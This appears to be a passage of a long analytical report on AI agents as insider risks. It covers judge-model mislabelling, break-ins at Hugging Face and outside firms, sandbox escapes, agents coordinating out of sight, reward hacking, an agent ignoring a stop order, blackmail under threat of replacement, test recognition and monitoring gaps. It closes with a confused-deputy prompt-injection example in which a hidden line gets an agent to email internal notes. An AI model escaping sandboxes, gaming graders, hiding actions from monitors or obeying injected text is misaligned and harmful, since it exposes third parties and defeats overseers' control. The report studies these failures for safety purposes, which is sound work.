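A further experiment gives stronger evidence about motive. AI companies use models to label the behaviour of other models, and can use those labels in training. Lynch and colleagues gave "judge" models 18 records in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as helping to run a surveillance system. The judges had to say whether Claude had followed the instruction, and the correct answer was always no.

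The researchers then varied what they told the judge about how the developer would use the label. When a correct label would help to train the refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 attempts. When a wrong label would have this effect instead, the figure dropped to 16.7%. For Opus 4.8, it dropped from 74.4% to 3.3%. The records and the correct answers were the same each time, so the stated consequence must have caused the change.

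Stricter wording of the question reduced Mythos Preview's wrong labels to 6.7%, mainly because the model then usually refused to give a label. Models from other developers were wrong much less often, but the records involved values that Claude models tend to defend, so the comparison between companies was not fair. If a company relied on such a judge, its honest staff could end up with false labels in their training data.

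### Reasons for doubt

None of this shows that models pursue goals of their own in everyday work. In its 2026 account of the four causes, Anthropic wrote of such goals, "We don't currently see this in practice". The company has an interest in saying so, but it also sees far more of its models' internal use than outsiders do, and it has published many unflattering incidents. It later described the July break-ins as alignment failures, but by that it meant motivated reasoning and recklessness in pursuit of an assigned task.

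Lynch and colleagues adjusted their scenarios until they found failures, so their rates don't predict how often the same models would misbehave at work. Gemini 3.1 Pro remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test. It interfered secretly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, but these are too few runs to tell whether suspecting a test made a difference. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* warns of similar behaviour but accepts that models may not act this way outside controlled, adversarial tests.

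Newer models do better on some tests. In November 2026 Anthropic published Siren, a test of whether models would use resources without permission to complete routine tasks. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in 25.8% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, and the Claude 5.5 series and Mythos 5.2 in between 0.6% and 1.6%. Anthropic deliberately weakened the test environments and left out the safeguards found in its released products, so these figures do not estimate everyday behaviour. Stating the rules explicitly reduced attempts to go beyond them, so careful staff can help by doing this.

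Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 keeps the company's August rating of catastrophic misalignment risk as low. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who often criticises the company's safety judgements, tentatively agreed with that rating for Mythos 5.2 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

But tests can also make a model look safer than it is. Qi and colleagues' cheating model appeared aligned in many of them. Anthropic examines four break-ins by its models in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) and admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It also accepts that its methods cannot yet rule out a model choosing to take catastrophic action. It is reasonable to think that deliberate sabotage by current models is rare or absent in ordinary use, but the tests are too weak to prove it.

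### What the case against the trusted-user argument needs

Critics of the trusted-user argument can refute its first premise without settling this. An overeager action or an honest mistake can do serious harm, and both can happen with an agent that has no goal beyond the user's task, so even someone who finds talk of scheming AI far-fetched can accept the objection. The mass shutdown that Anthropic's classifier blocked would have been expensive, even if the company could have restarted most of the jobs from saved copies.

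The worst outcomes that critics describe involve a model that corrupts safety research for months or shapes its successors without anyone noticing. Honest mistakes are unlikely to add up to that, because they don't consistently push in one direction. Overeager actions usually serve a single task, and the agent has no particular reason to hide them, so staff can often find and repair the damage. A model with a lasting goal could work towards it across many sessions, act when nobody was checking, and report that all was well, so each failure would do more harm and be less likely to be caught.

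Reward hacking blurs this division. Qi and colleagues' model carried out long series of attacks just to score well on a task, so a model may not need a lasting goal to do a lot of damage.

Anthropic's defence against all four causes is to block the dangerous action. This works well when the action is plainly dangerous, like deleting a shared branch. But a model pursuing its own goal could choose steps that each look harmless, and a classifier that sees only the user's messages and the agent's actions might approve every one. For such cases, Anthropic also monitors the model's written reasoning, which helps only if the model writes down what it is really doing.

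## Incidents in which no employee meant harm

In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into outside companies, leaked research and gave advice that exposed private data. Nobody has produced evidence that an employee wanted any of this. To judge whether stricter vetting would have helped, we need to know who ran the model, what they asked for, what it was allowed to do, what it did and what stopped it.

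### OpenAI's model for long tasks

OpenAI gave a limited number of staff access to an unreleased model that could work alone for very long periods and had already disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a test of the model on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark in which entrants train a small language model in as few steps as possible.

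OpenAI instructed the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The benchmark's instructions were to submit work on GitHub, where anyone can read it. When the model found a real improvement, it followed the benchmark's instructions instead of OpenAI's. Its sandbox, an isolated computer environment, blocked outside access, and the model spent an hour finding a way past the block. Earlier models had given up when they were blocked.

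OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same benchmark. The damage was small because the model disclosed only a better way of adjusting one training setting, but OpenAI could not undo the disclosure. The staff had told the model to keep the results inside the company, so more loyal staff would have made no difference.

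The model did not have permission to reach GitHub from its sandbox. Permissions can limit harm regardless of what a model is inclined to do, but only if the software enforcing them has no flaw the model can find.

In another session, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful private solutions to the problem it was working on, and it tried to obtain them. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model worked around the scanner and openly told the user it was doing so. The user had asked for a solution but had not asked the model to take others' private solutions.

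OpenAI paused internal access after incidents like these. It trained the model to remember instructions better during long sessions and added a monitor that reviews the whole session instead of one action at a time. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. In one missed case, the model tried without good reason to access other employees' machines, but failed. In another, it ran a command to shut down every process it had permission to shut down on its machine, but the command timed out.

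OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. It published this account on 20 July 2026, the same day its investigators linked a break-in at another company to OpenAI agents that were being tested.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The other company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the attack to ExploitGym, a set of 898 test tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a weakness in software and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyber attacks, so it ran them without many of the safeguards that customers' versions have. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

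No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the tasks, and some may have no solution. Agents that got stuck began looking for answers elsewhere. They found ways to reach the internet and leave messages for one another, and they divided up the work. Around 700 agents took part in the attack, according to the allegations summarised in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection to the tests, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports.

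Most of the agents had already got the flag they needed by cheating. They kept going because they had read about the test online and believed the grader would also check how they had found the flag. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the attack did not raise their scores. This was reward hacking, as in the training experiments described earlier, but here the agents attacked a real company.

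No employee told any of the agents to attack Hugging Face, and some of them recognised that the attack was a problem. One described it in its written reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" but continued to pursue its goal. Another waited until a fellow agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. Others saw what was happening and refused to take part.

Accounts differ on who discovered OpenAI's part in the attack. Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion, then disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI says that its own security alert on 19 July led it to the agents, and that it then notified Hugging Face. California sued OpenAI in November, and according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable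 Relief*, OpenAI learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. On either account, OpenAI did not stop the attack on Hugging Face while it was under way. By 19 July the agents had also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

People at OpenAI had seen warning signs. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage in a shared service. The leaders who dealt with the outage did not know how much the agents had been communicating. They repaired the service, which happened to wipe the messages, and the tests resumed. The agents soon set up a new message board.

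None of this suggests dishonesty. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Better communication between teams or better monitoring might have prevented the attack. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of agents in most of its internal coding work, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitor's detection with hindsight.

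### Anthropic's review of its own tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of three outside organisations.

The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for Anthropic. In each exercise, they had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a flag. According to the prompts, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the machines online. Nobody had told the models which systems they could attack, and the usual safeguards against cyber misuse were off. Unlike OpenAI's agents, these models did not have to get past a barrier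 to reach the internet.

The three models behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. In four runs it attacked the real company instead, and it got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. It recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but did not stop for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public registry for the programming language Python. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had run it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.
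- An unreleased research model could not reach its intended target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic had not noticed them either until it went looking. The earliest of these runs dated from April and went unnoticed for about three months.

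The search also missed an incident that Anthropic found in August while gathering records for METR. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January after it could not abort its task. The company then widened its search to 481 million transcripts. Automated scans selected 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

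Anthropic could have vetted everyone at both companies more strictly and still had the misunderstanding. Checking whether the test machines could reach the internet would have been more useful. So would reading the logs as the tests ran, since each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

### Two cases at Meta

In March 2026, outside any test, an internal agent at Meta gave advice on a company forum that led to two hours of unauthorised access to data. Meta replied that the agent had only answered a question. If so, the agent did not need permission to change who could see the data, because a person with that permission could act on its advice. Restricting an agent to giving advice therefore removes less risk than it seems to if staff follow the advice without checking it. Vetting employees might have mattered if someone had used the bad advice as cover for getting at the data,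 but nothing in Meta's reply suggests that.

In the other case, in February 2026, a director of AI safety at Meta had given an agent access to her own mailbox for private use. She told it to stop deleting her email, but it continued. She was both the user and the victim. Few users have better motives or more relevant expertise, so choosing a more trustworthy person would probably not have prevented this. She needed a reliable way to stop the agent, or an agent that could not delete email.

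The user noticed the problem and gave the right instruction, but the agent did not stop, so her expertise did not give her control over it. The case involved only one person's mailbox, and it provides little evidence about how agents behave inside AI companies, where monitoring may be much stronger.

### What the companies have not disclosed

The public knows about most of these incidents because the companies chose to describe them, and it knows little about others. According to the California complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents by the time of the lawsuit. If the figures are right, the public had heard about at most a third of the incidents, though most of them may have done no damage.

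Other evidence suggests that disclosure has been uneven. Collins (2026), in *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*, reported that OpenAI had delayed telling the public about a separate incident. On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents, in which it promised to favour transparency even when unsure how much an incident mattered (Mint, *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*).

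The complaint also alleges that, four days after that promise, an agent in a training run got out of its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. If that is accurate, detecting a problem quickly does not guarantee that anyone will intervene promptly. California has not yet had to prove any of these allegations in court.

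Outside reviewers have so far depended on what the companies show them. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's August report using only Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic had the right to redact or block the review but redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. When the review appeared in October, METR had already signed a separate agreement to investigate the four break-ins with much wider access. METR's November report on the pace of Anthropic's research is a separate project, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains.

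The disclosures also don't give a rate for ordinary work. Six harmful runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this may understate the risk. Anthropic's first search missed at least one harmful run, and it has not said in how many of the other runs Claude had an open connection and a reason to use it. Dividing four incidents by 481 million transcripts would be even less meaningful, because that collection includes many kinds of test and training run in which a break-in may have been impossible. No company has published a count of harmless sessions from its staff's everyday use to compare with the harmful ones.

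The danger in ordinary work is probably lower than the break-ins suggest, because the models had been told to attack something and lacked their usual safeguards. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely when nobody has asked Claude to carry out a cyber attack. That assessment does not apply to OpenAI's GitHub case, which began with a harmless research task.

### Were these human errors?

Many people have blamed the incidents on human error. Meta's reply about its forum agent suggested this, and a columnist argued that such agents act only within the parameters people set. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concluded that the cause of the Anthropic break-ins "was not a model deciding to break out". Anthropic itself first judged, in July, that the break-ins were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure.

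California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, argues in his complaint that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also rejected shifting the blame to machines, according to Actualno's *Калифорния съди OpenAI*. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, as Anews' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports.

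Bonta may well be right about who is responsible for the attack, but that does not settle what caused it. If a kennel leaves its gate open and a dog bites a passer-by, the kennel is at fault, but whether anyone is bitten also depends on the dog. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably" and often take destructive or deceptive actions to complete their tasks. Without that allegation, it would be much harder to argue that the attack was foreseeable.

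Human error explains some of the cases better than others:

| Case | What people got wrong | What that leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GitHub post | The sandbox had a flaw, and the benchmark's instructions conflicted with OpenAI's | The model spent an hour getting past a block that earlier models had accepted |
| Hugging Face | Safeguards were missing, and warnings did not reach the right people | Some agents carried on after noting that the attack was probably unauthorised |
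| Opus 4.7 | The machines were online, and the prompt set no limits on targets | The model knew that the company was real and attacked it anyway |
| Mythos 5 | The same faults in setup | The model dismissed strong evidence that it was on the real internet |
| Anthropic's research model | The same faults in setup | It misread evidence that the internet was real, but stopped when it realised its mistake |
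| Meta's forum agent | Somebody relied on bad advice | Why the agent gave bad advice |
| The deleted email | The agent had permission to delete | The agent continued after an order to stop |

The columnist's claim is wrong about the GitHub post, because OpenAI had set a limit and the model went past it, unless "parameters" means whatever the software makes possible. The claim fits Anthropic's break-ins better, since the connection was open and the prompts did not say which targets were off limits. The models had also been told something false about where they were.

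But Anthropic revised its assessment of those cases in September. It had first relied on Claude's written reasoning, which often described the internet as simulated. The company then reran the models from points partway through the incidents, with altered evidence. When the signs of a real environment were clearer, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the behaviour as biased reasoning combined with recklessness.

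The reruns gave more support to the human-error reading for Opus 4.7. It went ahead with the attack much less often when given clues that nobody had authorised it, so a clearer prompt might have prevented some of the harm. The research model continued the attack in most reruns, so its good behaviour in the original run seems to have been partly luck.

Two further comparisons help separate the effect of the model from that of its setup. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and standing instructions used in ChatGPT. Anthropic kept the setup the same and changed the model. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models always stated first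 that the environment was simulated, which it was, so their figure may not carry over to real systems. Still, the setup cannot explain the difference between models, because it was the same for all of them.

Anthropic also believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test machines had been offline as intended. This is compatible with its revised view, because the models' recklessness made the harm likely once the connection was open.

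The human-error reading traces the harm back to people, but this does not support the trusted-user argument, which is about people who want serious harm or allow it. The people here did neither knowingly. They misunderstood a partner, failed to pass on a warning or left a safeguard out of a test, and an honest employee can make any of these mistakes.

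## Whether the model itself should count as an insider

Under US government rules, someone can be an insider threat without meaning any harm. The 2012 *National Insider Threat Policy* defines an insider as any person with authorised access to a government resource, such as information, equipment or networks. The threat is that an insider will use this access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm the security of the United States. The Department of Commerce defines insider risk in almost the same words. The definition therefore depends on authorised access and a damaging action, not on motive.

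*Defining Insider Threats*, from CISA, the US federal cyber security agency, gives a definition of insider threat that suits other organisations. It covers carelessness and accidents, such as sending a confidential document to a competitor by mistyping an email address. By this standard, the people who left Anthropic's test machines online were an insider risk, even if they were honest. But CISA also defines an insider as a person, so the model that used the connection would not count.

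### Apollo's case for including models

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, published by Apollo Research in June 2026, argues that AI models now meet both parts of the definition. As evidence of access, it notes that the US military runs models on classified networks and that military staff can create agents that work with its most sensitive unclassified data.

Apollo matches behaviour from experiments to the government's existing categories of damaging actions. A model that secretly reported wrongdoing to outsiders could be leaking if the information was classified. A model that tampered with its task could be committing sabotage, and one that copied its own weights to an outside computer could be stealing government property. Mistakes count too, because officials already call accidental disclosures "spills".

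Apollo concludes that the insider risk from models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. Existing programmes may miss the risk from models because most of the rules define an insider as "a person" or "personnel". Apollo adds that models may pose the greater risk, since agencies already have working programmes for their staff.

Apollo tests models for AI companies, so it could benefit if agencies followed its recommendation to test them. But its case has become stronger since June, because the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July also took over one of OpenAI's own research clusters, which was real damage from the inside rather than a fictional scenario.

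"Functionally indistinguishable" could mean that deleting a database does the same harm whoever deletes it, which is obviously true. It could also mean that a programme designed for people would work on models, which depends on the details of how models compare with people.

### How far the comparison holds

The idea of insider access applies well to AI models. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, compare human and AI insiders from the viewpoint of personnel security, the field that deals with risks from trusted staff. They note that employees tend to accumulate permissions, often because nobody cancels the old ones when they change jobs. The same could happen to a model, or it could persuade a manager that it needed more access to do its work.

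Methods of deterring human insiders transfer poorly to a model. US agencies must have cleared staff sign an agreement acknowledging that the agency may monitor their activity and use the results against them, including in a criminal case. A model has no job or freedom to lose. A company can withdraw or retrain it, but in Anthropic's blackmail experiments the prospect of replacement prompted the models' threats. The nearest equivalent Martin and Mercer offer is deterring outsiders who might plant or manipulate a model.

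A model also has no life history to investigate. Programmes under the *National Insider Threat Policy* draw on background investigations, reports of foreign travel, financial disclosures and, where they exist, polygraph results. Martin and Mercer accept that none of the usual pre-employment checks applies directly to an AI. They suggest loose substitutes, such as treating the developer's published description of a model as its CV, or having a public body keep a record of models' past misconduct.

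Such a record would be less useful than an employee's, because a model's identity is less stable. Its behaviour may change when the developer retrains it or the user changes its instructions. Many copies also run at once. A commenter on *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans* imagined a team of 100 developers. If one repeatedly pushes out broken code, the company can dismiss that person and lose 1% of the team. If one of 100 agents running the same model does so, any remedy affects all 100. A strict response is therefore more disruptive, although a successful repair also reaches every copy.

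The essay, by Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is about the difference between outsiders and insiders. Facebook has an enormous number of users, but nothing they type into a post should let them read a stranger's private messages. Its engineers have much broader access, but there are far fewer of them. Shlegeris thinks AI agents combine the hard parts of both problems. They need an engineer's broad access to do an engineer's work, and their copies can outnumber the people defending the company, as outside attackers do.

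At Anthropic, agents already outnumber employees. Shlegeris was less sure that agents would need broad access, and some commenters thought narrow roles would be enough. If narrow roles are enough, having many agents is less worrying. The agents' speed makes them more worrying, because a human insider who works slowly gives colleagues time to notice.

According to Martin and Mercer, most known human insiders turned harmful after joining their organisation, rather than joining with hostile plans. A model may also change after a company starts using it, for example when somebody rewrites its instructions. But faults from training, such as a habit of cheating, are there from the first day. Checks before deployment may therefore matter more for models than checks before hiring do for people.

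### Testing as a form of vetting

The nearest equivalent of vetting for a model is testing it before use. A company can put a model through the same situation thousands of times, vary one detail and read its written reasoning, which no employer can do with a job applicant.

OpenAI now does something that resembles a background check followed by probation. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes safeguards that the company added for Astra, its most capable released model, after the Hugging Face attack. They include "blocking" alignment tests that a new model must pass before internal use, and a period of restricted use before more staff could use it as a coding agent.

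One of OpenAI's tests resembles a work trial. The company took 54,218 tasks from its employees' past sessions with coding agents and had Astra continue the work, with another model simulating the tools. An automated monitor flagged 34 tasks for behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, compared with 73 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of Astra's flagged tasks, the user had asked for an investigation of duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages.

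That is about one task in 1,600. The figure depends on an automated grader and a simulation, and it counts tasks instead of single actions, so it cannot be used as p in the earlier formula. But the requests came from OpenAI's own staff doing their normal work, so few published figures come closer to showing how often trusted users would get unwanted behaviour.

### When a model recognises a test

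Job applicants can adjust their behaviour because they know when they are being interviewed, so vetting uses records from years when they had no interview in mind. A new model has no such record, so if it can detect tests, the company may see only how it behaves when tested.

Recent models are fairly good at telling tests from real use when asked. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 746 conversations and agent sessions, of which 413 came from tests. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use. The scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. The study did not measure whether models think about tests unprompted or change their behaviour as a result.

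A company could search a model's reasoning for remarks about being tested, but finding none is weak evidence that the model didn't recognise the test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned being tested without prompting in 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

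Apollo tested Astra for strategic deception and sabotage, and the model's reasoning referred to being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high effort setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo saw little misbehaviour. But according to OpenAI, Apollo had only three days, and the model recognised so often that it was being tested that Apollo did not consider the low rates substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction.

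In OpenAI's simulated work trial, Astra recognised a test less often, in 9.6% of its sessions. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. So the recognition that Astra wrote down does not explain its improvement, but unwritten recognition still could.

It is less clear whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites one experiment in which adding or removing reasoning about tests changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which it had at most small effects on their answers. Both results could be right, since answering a question is different from deciding whether to hide an action. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that recognising a test and acting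 on that recognition are separate abilities, so a good score on the first does not imply the second.

A model that thinks its situation isn't real may instead behave worse than it would in real use, in which case the test exaggerates the danger. In Anthropic's break-ins, models dismissed signs that they were on the real internet, so mistaking a real situation for a test can itself contribute to harm.

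More realistic tests help up to a point. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the institute mixed its staff's real coding sessions with similar ordinary tasks run through its testing software, and the models it asked to tell them apart did barely better than chance. But the two Claude models could distinguish real sessions from its tests of whether a model would sabotage research. A likely reason is that such a test has to offer an opportunity for sabotage, and ordinary work seldom offers one as convenient. If so, sabotage tests, which are the ones companies most need, are also the hardest to disguise as real work.

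### Situations the tests leave out

Even a model that never recognised a test could behave differently in a situation that nobody had tried. In one test of Astra, OpenAI set extremely hard hacking tasks and planted a tempting but off-limits target nearby. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never attacked it.

AISI also gave Astra difficult hacking tasks in a simulation where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets, such as trying to get harmful code into other people's software. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, it did so in only 2 of 500 runs.

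A company that had run only OpenAI's test, or only AISI's test with the stricter wording, would have thought Astra much safer than the other runs suggest. Employees' everyday requests are often as vague about limits as the wording that produced 60 attacks. AISI's result is less certain because Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute does not yet know how much this affected Astra's actions. OpenAI also warns that finding no attacks in its test does not show that Astra would stay within every limit elsewhere.

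*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) goes further and claims that no test before deployment can detect an AI insider. This is true by definition, because the survey defines an AI insider as an agent that behaves correctly in tests and goes wrong only afterwards. Many real faults are easier to find. OpenAI's work trial and AISI's simulation both exposed unwanted behaviour without harming anyone.

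Testing a model still gives better evidence than vetting its users, because the model chooses the actions. Testing can lower p, the chance of a harmful and unrequested action, but it does not set an upper limit on p for situations outside the tests.

### Whether "insider" is the right word

Some people object that "insider" suggests a motive and a character, which a model may not have. The malicious insiders CISA describes want money or revenge, for example after missing a promotion. Even Martin and Mercer, who favour the comparison, find the idea of a model's personality somewhat dubious, because instructions shape its behaviour so heavily. They discuss an experiment in which a model was told that management disapproved of insider trading, but traded shares on a tip anyway and then hid its reasons. They argue that an employee would understand that disapproval means "don't", but the model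 may simply have pursued its stated goal of making money.

However, Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to serve a user's goals, and that studies of its internal workings indicated the model was aware that these actions were transgressive. That fits "wittingly" better than "unwittingly", although the motive was not greed or a grudge.

This objection need not rule out the official definition, which requires no motive. But replacing "person" with "person or program" would make the definition too broad. It would then cover a backup script, which has authorised access and can destroy data, though few people would call it an insider. An engineer can read the script to find out what it will do, but a model chooses its steps as it goes, and nobody can reliably predict them from its weights. That unpredictability is a good reason to test and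 monitor the model, whether or not it counts as an insider.

Most of Apollo's recommendations therefore still apply if the model is not called an insider. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* recommends that agencies test models in the settings where they will work, monitor them continuously, and add controls that prevent harm even if a model gets past the tests and the monitoring. It also recommends that agencies decide in advance which behaviour would lead them to revoke a model's access. These measures make sense for a system with broad permissions and unpredictable behaviour, as does giving each agent its own account.

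The measures that depend on human psychology apply less well to models. Apollo's list of measures to adapt includes the guidelines for judging whether people may see classified information, and early intervention with staff who seem likely to do something damaging. A manager may be able to calm a resentful employee before they do any harm, but the equivalent for a model would be retraining it or changing its instructions, which is engineering work.

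The label is still useful in government, where agencies must already run insider threat programmes, with a senior official in charge and monitoring of activity on classified networks. Counting models as insiders would be a quick way to make these programmes cover them, though lawmakers could also extend the requirement to AI agents by name. An AI company needs neither change, because it can already stop its staff from using a model that fails its tests.

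## The confused deputy problem in AI agents

A model that passes all of its developer's tests and has an honest user can still end up working for a stranger. Since 1988, the computer security term for this has been "confused deputy", meaning a program that uses its own authority for a party that lacks that authority and has led the program to do so. A "deputy" here is anything that acts on behalf of others.

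### A compiler that overwrote the billing file

The name comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that turns code written by people into a form the computer can run. The compiler was in a directory called SYSX. Customers could give it the name of a file to receive debugging output, which helps programmers find faults in their code. Tymshare also wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so the compiler recorded them in a file in SYSX called STAT. To make this possible, the company gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in that directory. The customers' billing records were in SYSX too, in a file called BILL. The failure then took four steps:

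1. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output.
2. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file for writing.
3. The operating system checked whether the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX, and it had.
4. The compiler wrote the debugging output over the billing records, and Tymshare lost them.

Hardy considered the obvious repairs and found a fault in each. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but some people had legitimate access to files there. It could refuse to write to any file named BILL, but SYSX contained other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever another appeared.

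The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until Tymshare gave the compiler its licence. To foresee the problem, someone would have had to examine every case where the compiler wrote a file.

Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and Tymshare, the company that licensed it, and had no way to keep the two separate. The customer told the compiler where to write, but its authority to write there came from Tymshare, and the operating system checked only that authority.

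*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) turns this into a definition with four conditions:

- A user lacks some privilege.
- The deputy has that privilege.
- The user sends the deputy a request.
- As a consequence, the deputy uses the privilege.

Hardy does not say whether the customer meant to destroy the billing records, but the definition applies either way because it does not require bad intent.

### Ambient authority and capabilities

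The compiler's licence is an example of ambient authority, which is permission that a system applies automatically to a program's requests. The program does not have to specify which permission it is using or on whose behalf. A file name identifies a file but does not grant permission to use it, so when the customer passed the name BILL to the compiler, the system applied the compiler's permission instead of the customer's.

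Tymshare first added a command that let the compiler "switch hats", or choose which of its two authorities to use. The compiler could then open the debugging file under the customer's authority, so an attempt to open BILL would fail. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and the system had other kinds of permission besides access to files. The rules for opening a file were already complicated, with fourteen "ands" and "ors" when Hardy last wrote them down.

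His preferred remedy was capabilities. A capability is a reference that identifies a thing and authorises whoever holds it to use that thing in a certain way, much as a hotel key card opens one room. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for STAT. A customer who wanted debugging output would include in the request a capability for the file that should receive it, which would give the compiler the right to write there. A customer without a capability for BILL could not send output to it just by knowing its name.

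Hardy worked for Key Logic, whose KeyKOS operating system was built on capabilities, so his employer stood to gain from this conclusion, but his reasoning about the compiler is sound. He also warned that adding capabilities to conventional systems sometimes combined the disadvantages of both, which is a problem for any company whose existing systems rely on accounts and lists of permissions.

### One request for a summary

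An agent that works under an employee's credentials has ambient authority too, since servers apply the employee's permissions to every call it makes. Suppose an engineer at an AI company asks an agent to summarise a technical document that an outside developer has posted online. The developer has hidden a prompt injection in the document, a line that asks any AI model reading it to email the team's notes on its next model to a given address.

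1. The agent fetches the document, and the harness adds all of it to the model's input, including the hidden line.
2. The model writes a call to open the team's notes. The file server checks the engineer's token, finds that she may read them, and sends them.
3. The model writes a call to email the notes to the address. The mail server checks the same token, finds that she may send email, and delivers the message.
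4. The model writes an accurate summary of the document, and the engineer reads it and goes back to work.

According to the logs, the engineer opened a web page, read a file she uses every day and sent an email. Both servers applied their rules correctly. Her request was honest, clear and harmless. The developer who wrote the hidden line had no account at the company, and nobody there had vetted them.

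The example meets all four conditions but differs from Hardy's case in one way. The person who ran the program at Tymshare had no right to the file, whereas here the person who runs the agent has the right and the harmful request comes from someone else.

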